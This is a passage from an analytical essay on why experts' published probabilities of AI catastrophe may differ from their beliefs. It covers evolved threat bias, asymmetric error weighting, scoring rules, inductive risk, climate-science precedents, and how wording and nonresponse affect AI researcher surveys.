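Kurzban accepts that false beliefs might evolve for other reasons, such as impressing onlookers, but thinks accurate ones are generally more useful for decisions. This objection is strongest when many decisions depend on the same belief, as they do with AI risk. Suppose the true probability of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and a drastic countermeasure would remove that danger but carry a 3% risk of an equally bad disaster. Someone whose caution had raised their estimate to 10% would support the countermeasure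 and make everyone less safe. Johnson and colleagues' reasons apply better to split-second reactions than to forecasts, because an expert making a forecast has weeks to think and can write down the calculation.

### Does the theory explain estimates of AI risk?

Some critics have dismissed fears about AI by attributing them to evolved threat detection. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) called the worries of very smart people a form of paranoia "owed to our evolved psychology". The Los Angeles Times opinion article *The real reason we’re afraid of robots* (2020) traced stories of AI takeover to people's discomfort with a mixture of matter and mind, as in the golem of Jewish legend, an artificial being made of clay.

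One reason to take the suggestion seriously is that warnings about AI often describe a hostile agent with hidden intentions, the kind of danger that people supposedly evolved to over-detect. Another is that fear seems to change what people perceive. In one study that Haselton and Nettle describe, participants who had watched a frightening film saw more anger in photographs of men's neutral faces, especially those of Black and Arab men.

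But the same theory predicts optimism when failure does little harm and success brings a large benefit, because people who overestimate their chances will try more often and may do better for it. Haselton and Nettle expect people to be too fearful of outside dangers and too confident in their own efforts. They cite a finding that people think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers. AI developers are more like drivers, so they might underestimate the danger from systems they think they can control. The forum essay *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* also treats biases as adding to the danger, because they impair people's assessment of it.

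The theory could even explain why someone would build a technology they consider deadly. A lab employee might be too fearful of AI in general and too confident that their own company will handle it safely. This might describe the Anthropic employees who publicly warn of extinction while working on more capable models. But if the theory can account for high estimates, low estimates and mixtures of the two, none of them is much evidence for it. Haselton and Nettle had a similar difficulty with people's tendency to underestimate their chances of falling ill. This looks like the opposite of over-detecting danger, but they explain it as overconfidence in one's own efforts to stay well.

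Another difficulty is that the theory concerns dangers that recurred over many generations. Snakes killed some people but not others, so selection could favour the wary. Human extinction has never happened, and it would leave no survivors for selection to favour. Haselton and Nettle note that people readily fear snakes and spiders but not electrical outlets, which are now much more dangerous. If AI is more like an outlet than a snake, people may fear it too little. Whether it triggers an ancient fear might then depend on how it is described. A scheming robot might frighten people more than an equally deadly software fault.

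It's also unclear whether people inherit biases about matters this abstract. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that evolution may have biased the senses and reactions such as disgust, but argues that people learn their biases about things they can't perceive. For example, women past menopause and women who strongly want a committed relationship don't show the usual doubt about men's commitment. If Fox is right, an AI researcher might demand too little evidence of danger after years among colleagues who stress how bad it would be to miss a real danger. Researchers from a community with other concerns might have the opposite bias.

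#### What would count as evidence

To test whether over-detecting danger means holding false beliefs, researchers would have to measure experts' beliefs separately from the action they favour. They could give experts the same evidence about an AI system, tell half of them that missing a danger would be disastrous and the other half that it would be a nuisance, and pay everyone for accuracy alone. If the first group gave higher probabilities of danger, the stakes would be distorting their estimates.

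That still wouldn't show that the distortion had evolved. To test for that, researchers could describe equally probable harms as the work of a hostile agent or as an accident, or show some experts a frightening film first, as in the study of faces. They would need questions that resolve within a year or two, so they could see whether the frightened group was less accurate or had only noticed a danger the others missed. They would also have to rule out other influences. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that people's views of AI depend on how close they are to the technology, what they know about it and how the media present it.

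None of the experiments described above did this with AI experts. The participants, many of them students, judged sounds, faces, potential partners and hidden colours. The theory may explain part of some experts' estimates, but we can't tell from these experiments how large that part is, or even whether correcting for it would lower or raise the estimates.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

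A belief can have a poor origin and still be true. A man who is afraid of every dog will also be afraid of the one that is about to bite him. Even if somebody showed that experts fear AI because their ancestors had to watch for enemies, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. The Los Angeles Times article concedes that its own explanation doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible.

Learning how a belief arose can still change how much weight it deserves as evidence. Suppose a reader puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3% and then hears an expert's warning. The reader assumes the expert would give this warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. The warning is then twice as probable if the danger is real, so the reader's estimate should rise to about 6%. If the reader later learns that the expert would have given the warning 80% of the time either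 way, the warning carries no information and the estimate should return to 3%. It shouldn't fall below 3%, because a worthless warning isn't evidence of safety. The same applies to an optimist whose reassurance turns out to come from overconfidence.

A distorted judgment can still respond to the facts. In Haselton and Buss's courtship studies, men saw more sexual interest than women did in the same behaviour, but the two sexes agreed closely on which kinds of behaviour showed more of it, with a correlation above 0.90. Haselton and Nettle conclude that people can be both biased and accurate in this sense. AI experts might similarly overstate every risk and still rank the risks correctly. For instance, if fear had doubled all the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, halving them would not change the roughly fivefold difference between the estimates for rapid and slow AI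 progress.

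## Why the number an expert reports may differ from the number believed

An expert can hold an accurate belief about a risk and still report a different number. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks there is a 2% chance that a river will flood a town this winter. Residents will be furious if the forecaster announces 2% and the town floods, but few will complain if the forecaster announces 17% and the town stays dry. The forecaster might therefore announce 17%, perhaps without noticing the adjustment. This is a response bias. It changes the forecaster's choice of what to announce and leaves the belief at 2%, but anyone who hears 17% will assume the forecaster believes it.

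### How unequal costs change the report

Suppose the forecaster wants the squared error of the forecast to be small. If the forecaster reports a probability q, the squared error is (1 − q)² when the flood happens and q² when it doesn't. Suppose also that the forecaster counts the error w times as heavily when the flood happens. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected loss is

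pw(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when

q = pw/(pw + 1 − p)

When w is 1, the best report, q, equals the forecaster's actual belief, p. When p is 2% and w is 10, the best report is 0.2/1.18, or 17%. This is the same as multiplying the odds by w, so 1 to 49 becomes 10 to 49. Few experts would do this calculation, but one who intuitively leans toward the safer error could report a similar number.

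The adjustment is proportionally largest for small probabilities. A weight of 10 raises a belief of 0.1% almost tenfold, to about 1%, but it raises a belief of 50% only to 91%.

A listener who knows w can work backwards to the belief:

p = q/(q + w(1 − q))

The trouble is that the listener usually knows only q. A report of 10% could come from any of these forecasters:

| Weight on errors when the catastrophe happens | Belief behind a report of 10% |
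|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.11% |

The forecaster in the first row worries more about raising a false alarm than about missing a catastrophe, and so reports a lower probability than they believe. The listener cannot work out which row is right, because there is only one equation for two unknowns. Two researchers who report 10% and 2% could hold the same belief, if the first uses a weight of about 5.4 and the second a weight of 1.

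The number an expert reports can also differ from the one they believe when they aren't weighing the costs of error. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, describe experiments in which people saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and stated how likely it was that the chips came from each. People moved toward the right answer, but less far than Bayes' rule required. In one study, their answers were close to optimal near the starting odds the experimenter gave, but not extreme enough further away. An expert who thinks a catastrophe almost impossible, but has the same reluctance to state extreme odds, might report too high a number.

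### Estimating the weight from a track record

Economists have a way to estimate w for people who make many forecasts. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) studied 108 professional forecasters who had each predicted US output growth in at least 20 quarterly surveys. Ninety of them predicted too little growth on average. This looks irrational if predicting too little is as bad for a forecaster as predicting too much. Under that assumption, 29 of the 108 records failed a standard statistical test that only about 5 should fail by chance. When the test allowed one kind of error to be worse than the other, the failure rate fell to about 5%, the rate expected by chance.

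A forecaster who dreads predicting too much growth will aim low, so their underpredictions will add up to more than their overpredictions. In the simplest version of the method, the ratio of the two totals is the weight the forecaster puts on overpredictions relative to underpredictions. If someone's underpredictions add up to 6 percentage points over the years and their overpredictions to 4, they must have counted overpredictions 1.5 times as heavily. Most of the forecasters had weights between 1 and about 2.3, and such modest weights make the explanation more believable than weights in the hundreds would.

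The same method works for probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 17% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated dangers and 20 of them occur. The forecasts were 83 points too low 20 times, for a total of 1,660 points, and 17 points too high 980 times, for a total of 16,660. The second total is about ten times the first, so w is about 10.

But a forecaster who believed 17% every time, and weighed both errors equally, would have the same record. The method therefore has to assume that people use their information well. Elliott and colleagues could test part of this assumption by checking whether a single weight fits a person's errors in different circumstances, such as after a large error and after a small one. They caution that the check is weak with so few forecasts per person. A mistaken belief and an unequal weight can also cancel out, leaving forecasts that look unbiased.

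Some of their evidence suggests that a forecaster's employer matters. A second survey recorded where people worked. The hypothesis that a forecaster is rational and gives equal weight to errors in either direction failed for none of the 6 academics, 1 of 12 industry economists and 6 of 15 forecasters in banking. These groups are tiny, but the pattern is consistent with forecasters weighing errors by what they cost their employers.

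Forecasts of extinction leave no such record. Estimating w from the same person's forecasts of smaller harms would help only if w were the same for both. Someone might weigh a missed recession twice as heavily as a false alarm, but a missed extinction a thousand times as heavily.

### Paying forecasters to be honest

Another approach is to reward honest forecasts. Under a *proper scoring rule*, forecasters earn the most on average by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a sponsor could pay each forecaster $100 minus $100 times the squared error. A forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is 2% will earn an average of $98.04 by reporting 2% and $95.79 by reporting 17%. This removes the motive to shade the report if the forecaster cares only about the payment, but a forecaster who is willing to give up $2.25 on average to make the public take floods more seriously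 will still report 17%.

A sponsor can pay for a forecast about extinction only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who reported a probability of q receives $100 × (1 − q²), so a report of zero earns the most, whatever the forecaster believes. A scoring rule that is proper for floods, meaning that forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe, would therefore reward them for reporting no risk of extinction.

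A bet can avoid this problem by paying the pessimist first and requiring repayment if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% should accept $100 now and agree to repay up to $111. For someone who puts the chance at 2%, the limit is $102. These limits differ by $9 over a decade, a gap that ordinary differences in how people value money now and later could easily hide.

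*Reciprocal scoring* pays forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, which avoids waiting for the outcome. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 11/15*). Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends it as a supplement to ordinary forecasting tournaments, which are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

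The method still depends on what forecasters expect one another to report. If each thinks the others will exaggerate, each will earn most by predicting the exaggerated number. The good result on answerable questions doesn't rule this out for extinction, where forecasters may have stronger reasons to skew their forecasts in one direction and those forecasts can't be checked against an outcome.

### Whether experts should weigh the costs at all

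Shading a report may not always be a fault. Some philosophers have argued that scientists can't avoid weighing the harm their errors could do, and shouldn't try to. *Inductive risk* is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) points out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on the harm a mistake would do. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had been willing to accept when they exploded the first atomic bomb.

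Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. Declaring the batch safe would then mislead the physician, and applying the stricter standard to both would make the veterinarian throw away usable vaccine. The laboratory can serve both by reporting the probability that the batch is free of live virus and letting each decide whether to use it.

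Rudner anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis strong enough. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he counted Rudner's objection among the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his account looks little like real science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them.

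Rudner's objection is less of a problem for probability reports than it may seem. High stakes give an expert good reason to spend another month checking an estimate before publishing it, but no reason to expect the extra checking to raise the estimate rather than lower it.

Douglas (2000) raised a harder problem for Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that the consequences of error also bear on choices scientists make long before they report anything. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for tumours. Others re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 for the paper industry. Each examination produced different counts, and the 1990 group had to settle its disagreements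 by majority vote.

If a pathologist treats every borderline growth as harmless, dioxin will look safer and more people may be exposed to it, while treating every one as cancer may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding which slides came from which rats wouldn't fully solve the problem, because rats on the higher doses had visible liver damage, so pathologists could still tell which animals were heavily dosed. Most of the borderline growths were in those animals.

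Scientists also had to choose how to extend the results to lower doses. They could assume that dioxin causes no cancer below some threshold, or that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The study used only 50 female rats per dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point increase in cancer, so the data couldn't show which assumption was right. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that didn't.

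People who test AI models make similar choices. Someone reading a transcript may have to decide whether a model deceived its user or made a mistake, and a minister who sees only "2%" can't tell how that person classified the doubtful cases. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore never complete. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) defends the argument for risk assessment in particular, on the ground that some of the tradeoffs can't be resolved by any formal method.

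The severity of a catastrophe does not justify raising the final estimate of its probability. Douglas herself insists that wanting something to be true is no argument that it is. Experts should show the choices behind their numbers where possible. Pathologists can report clear tumours and borderline growths separately, and forecasters can give one probability for each disputed assumption, so that decision-makers can apply their own costs of error. A study may involve too many small judgments to list them all, but it should list the few that change the answer by a factor of ten.

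### Counting the costs twice

Shading does the most harm when the person receiving the number has already allowed for the costs, as the trucking company had when its mechanic overstated the chance of faulty brakes. Suppose a government is considering a $2 billion precaution that would avert a $100 billion loss, so its alarm threshold is 2%. An expert believes the probability of the loss is 0.5% but reports 5% to be safe. The government therefore spends $2 billion to avert an expected loss of $0.5 billion.

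If the government knew the expert's weight, which is about 10.5 here, it could correct the reported number. An expert with that weight who believed exactly 2% would report about 18%, so the government should act only on reports above 18%. In practice, the government won't know the weight, and the expert may not either.

The error grows with every person who handles the estimate. Suppose a safety tester, a manager and a ministerial adviser each multiply the odds by 10. A belief of 0.5% becomes 4.8%, then 33%, and reaches the minister as 83%.

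Double counting can also make the reported number too low. An adviser who fears causing needless panic might report a true 5% risk as 0.5%. A government that takes precautions only above 2% would then do nothing about a danger that justified them.

One way to catch the error is to ask the expert why the number isn't lower. If the answer is "we can't risk being wrong", the number probably already includes the consequences of error. Another is to ask whether the estimate would change if the same event did a tenth of the damage. It also helps to ask what the expert means by "conservative", since a safety engineer may use it for a deliberately high estimate and a climate scientist for a deliberately low one.

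### Reasons to overstate

The expert's own interests can act like w. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, report that sceptics have for two decades accused climate scientists of exaggerating dangers to win publicity and research money. The sceptics often quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who said that scientists who want public support have to "offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. In the full passage, Schneider described a conflict between being effective and being honest, and hoped that scientists would be both. The quotation is decent evidence that the temptation exists, but it doesn't show that scientists gave in to it. Another climatologist, James Risbey, examined how the research literature used words such as "catastrophic" and "urgent" and found that the science supported them.

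People who accuse AI companies of hyping their products assume a similar motive, since a warning that a product could overpower humanity also advertises how capable it is. But the same warning may frighten customers and invite regulation, so Anthropic's approaching stock market listing could have given its employees a reason either to speak up or to keep quiet.

Group loyalty can lead experts to report a higher or lower number than they believe. Katja Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI, observes that voicing a fear often comes to mark a person as belonging to a political or social side. Members of that side then get support for voicing the fear and may be embarrassed to voice it too quietly, while members of the other side are embarrassed to voice it at all. If this happens among AI researchers, colleagues will approve of a high estimate in some workplaces and ridicule it in others.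 People also choose where to work, so a difference in estimates between workplaces might reflect sincere beliefs.

### Reasons to understate

Companies that sell or discharge something dangerous can gain a lot from a lower estimate of its risk. The 1990 re-examination of the dioxin slides, which the paper industry requested, reduced the estimated risk, and Maine relaxed its rules as a result. The new count may still have been right, because toxicologists had revised their categories for liver growths a few years earlier.

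People may also play down a danger to avoid looking foolish. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in an essay on why there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, and that no event will do the same for AI before it is too late.

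Grace agrees that embarrassment probably makes people less cautious, but doubts much of the rest. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people stayed in their seats even with a fire alarm ringing. Scientists and governments acted on ozone damage without any single moment that freed everyone from embarrassment. She also questions whether the groups in the experiment were biased at all. The smoke was harmless, so the students who stayed put were right, and people on their own may be too easily frightened.

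The students who had stayed said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire, and put the smoke down to steam, air conditioning or even a "truth gas". They didn't describe hiding their fear. If they were being truthful, sitting among calm people had changed their beliefs as well as their behaviour. An AI researcher surrounded by relaxed colleagues could likewise sincerely give a low estimate, and a scoring rule that rewards honesty wouldn't correct it.

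### What happened in climate science

Climate scientists face both kinds of pressure, and some of their projections can now be compared with what happened. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the projected range. The panel's first report had overestimated both sea level rise and warming, but after reviewing several such comparisons, Brysse and colleagues concluded that underprediction was more common. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attribute it to scientists' ideals of restraint and their fear of raising false alarms.

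The fear of being called alarmist had some basis. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of trying to create a panic, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

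A low projection doesn't by itself show that scientists reported less than they believed, since they may have been wrong. The most direct evidence that they did is an interview in which Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, the scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures they published. This is one man's impression of his colleagues, though another contributor to the reports, Neil Harris, agreed that they had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities.

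Leaving an uncertain quantity out of an estimate can have the same effect as reporting a low number. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise in sea level of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Its scientists had no reliable model of how fast the polar ice sheets might start to slide into the sea, so they made no allowance for a future acceleration. Soon afterwards, some researchers published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the report's scientists defended the omission as the best judgment possible at the time, and they may well have been right, but a reader who saw only the range would have assumed that the acceleration was zero when it was unknown.

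In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg disputes that climate scientists have been too timid, writing that their projections have been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s. The two views are compatible if scientists got the overall warming about right but underestimated particular effects, such as melting ice. Several of the reviews behind the case for timidity also draw on the same few measurements, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reviews would be.

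AI researchers may not understate risks to the same degree. The IPCC's figures come from large committees that must reach agreement, and Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more prone to understatement than individuals. Many of the best-known AI estimates are remarks by one person in an interview or a post, where no committee tones them down and a striking number attracts more attention. The climate record is therefore a better guide to a consensus document such as the *International AI Safety Report* than to an individual's p(doom).

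Researchers could measure some of these pressures directly by asking AI experts the same question twice, once anonymously and once under their own names, with half answering anonymously first. If the signed answers were lower, fear of looking alarmist would probably be the stronger influence, and if they were higher, publicity or loyalty would be. Because experts might repeat their first answer to be consistent, the fairest comparison would use only each expert's first answer.

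## Reading a survey: how the question was put and who answered

Anonymous experts don't have to worry about their colleagues' reactions, but the wording of a question can still affect their answers, and some experts are more likely to respond than others. Both problems affect *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their much-quoted median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad was 5%.

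The researchers answered in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so the figure reflects past opinion. Katja Grace's research group ran another round in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

### Four versions of one question

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the people they reached took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes.

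Nearly everyone answered a question about the long run. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also received one of three more direct questions at random. For the first, they estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The third was the same as the first, but with a limit of 100 years.

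| Event | People answering | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome in the long run | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it is twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

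The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% is less impressive than it looks, because people answer in round numbers. If 47% of people answer 10% or more, the median is 5%, and if 51% do, it is 10%. Random groups of this size would differ by four percentage points by chance about one time in ten. The share of people above a fixed level is therefore a steadier guide than the median when comparing two versions of a question.

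Wording had a much larger effect on the same researchers' forecasts of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, it reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The earlier questions might explain the difference, since the people who forecast occupations had just considered particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

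The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Some respondents had to name the year in which the chance of machines outperforming people at every task would reach 50%, and they put it 17 years away. Others had to give the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Format alone could therefore easily produce a twofold difference between two surveys, even when the respondents are experts forecasting their own field.

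It's also unclear what disaster the respondents had in mind. All four versions of the question covered more than extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. A headline that presents the 5% as the chance of everyone dying therefore misreports the result.

### Why the mean was three times the median

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the basic version of the question and a median of 5%. Ten imaginary respondents would produce the same mean and median if they answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78%. Nobody can be more than five points below the median, but the most worried respondent is 73 points above it. If that person drops out, the mean falls to 9.3% and the median stays at 5%.

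The choice between the mean and the median can settle a decision. A precaution with an alarm threshold of 10% would be worthwhile at the mean of 16.2% but not at the median of 5%. The median describes the researcher in the middle, and a few careless or extreme answers barely affect it. The mean is the right figure for a decision-maker who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, because a small chance that the most worried ones are right adds a lot to the overall risk. Few decision-makers would trust all respondents equally when they disagree this much and some had hardly considered the subject, but it is also hard to justify ignoring the worried minority altogether.

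On the question about long-run outcomes, the median was again 5% but the mean was only 9%. This question covered, if anything, a broader event, and respondents had to assume that extremely capable machines would exist, so its mean should probably have been higher than the other question's 16.2%. The answer format may explain why it was lower, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes and could give disaster a high probability only by lowering the others.

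Opinion can also change while the median stays the same. The median for that same question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers became less worried on average in the year after ChatGPT appeared, even though they came to expect human-level machines 13 years sooner. Grace and colleagues also mention a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same conferences, in which the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was only 2%.

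### Percentages, odds and other people's forecasts

Format had a much larger effect in an experiment on members of the public, run alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. College graduates who estimated the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

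The two groups differed in both the answer format and the examples, so the experiment can't show which of these lowered the estimates. A further test could give some people the examples but ask for a percentage, and ask others for odds without examples. The experiment also doesn't show which answer is better. Most of these people probably had no number in mind before they were asked. Someone answering on a scale from 0 to 100 may naturally choose 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Someone who has just read about lightning may look for a number that sounds rarer than lightning.

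AI researchers might make the same mistake on a smaller scale. AI Impacts doubts it, because someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny fractions of a percent. This is a good argument against shrinking the researchers' 5% to one in a million, but a weaker one against the possibility that some of them would have said 1% if they had first compared AI with other risks.

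It also argues that people who think harder about AI risk will come across other unlikely events to compare it with, so if such comparisons lowered estimates, these people should give lower ones. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment, 9% against 5% for those who had thought about it little. But worried people may also think about it more, which could hide an effect of the comparisons.

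Critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that earlier estimates had influenced its experts. The background material on AI risk included seven such estimates: 5% four times, 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, close to the most common figure. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*.

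The list can't be the whole explanation, because superforecasters saw it too and gave a far lower median. They might be better at resisting an anchor, but that would need separate evidence. The anchor could also have held some estimates down. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, thought others had treated the 10% on the list as the extreme view and hadn't wanted to go above it. Organisers could measure the effect by showing the list to a random half of the forecasters, or by collecting everyone's first estimates before showing it.

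### What counts as a catastrophe

The panel publicised by the University of Queensland consisted of 272 experts from 37 countries. It judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. Researchers at MIT and Queensland questioned the experts in three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, experts rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers.

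The panel's threshold of a million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of one in ten is roughly 800 times as high. The panel's alternative threshold, a $100 billion loss, is less than a thousandth of annual world output. For thresholds as low as the panel's, 10% may well be a sensible estimate.

The question format may have raised the numbers as well. For each risk, experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what would happen might spread it evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe for every risk. The published figures are also means, so a minority with high estimates could have raised some of them above 10% even if most experts gave lower figures.

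Readers can't add the 18 probabilities together either. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they could only happen together, set off by a single event such as a huge cyberattack, the chance would be 10%. The separate estimates don't show which case is closer to what the experts believe.

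The experts also estimated each risk assuming that organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Even then, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five, including cyberattacks and weapons, stayed above 10%. This part of the design is unusually helpful for decisions because comparing the two answers gives an estimate of e, the fraction of the danger that precautions remove. If a risk fell from 16% to 12%, for example, e would be a quarter.

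The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable and require action. That is reasonable, but how much action is justified still depends on the size of the loss. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, which would justify spending $1 billion on a precaution that removed a quarter of the danger. It wouldn't by itself justify a worldwide halt to AI development, which someone might defend if the 10% were a chance of extinction.

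### When a percentage isn't a probability

In the first report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The experts had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, pick the rapid scenario, out of three, as the closest match to what had happened.

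A forecast of how people will vote can be very different from a probability, and experts with different beliefs can give almost the same forecast. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. This expert will answer 23% while believing that the chance of rapid progress is zero. Another expert thinks the chance is 20%, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. This expert should answer 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%.

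After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a good reason to ask such an unusual question, since people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. But some panelists may have made the same mistake when they answered, and at least one later admitted it. If so, the 23% mixes answers to two different questions, and correcting the report's wording can't separate them.

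The choice of scenarios may also have affected the answers. Even the slowest of the three included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Experts who expected less progress still had to treat it as the closest match, and seeing it described as slow may have led others to expect more.

This error affects estimates of risk because people's fears depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. Suppose an analyst thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. Using 23% as the probability of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%. If the experts actually believed that probability was 10%, the overall risk would be 2.8%. The error doesn't affect the panel's direct forecasts of catastrophe, which don't depend on this calculation.

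### Who replied

When 85% of the people who receive a survey don't answer it, those who do may have different opinions from the rest. A fairly small difference in response rates could shift the median in the 2023 survey. Of the people who answered, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. If the true share among all the researchers was only 50%, response rates of about 17% among the more worried half and 13% among the others would be enough to produce that result. If the gap was any larger, the true median was below 5%.

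AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that worried people didn't distort the result much. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people left in protest over the questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, for extinction or disempowerment, and they probably didn't join the survey out of concern about something they had hardly considered. A large distortion is therefore unlikely, though a gap as small as 17% against 13% would be difficult to detect.

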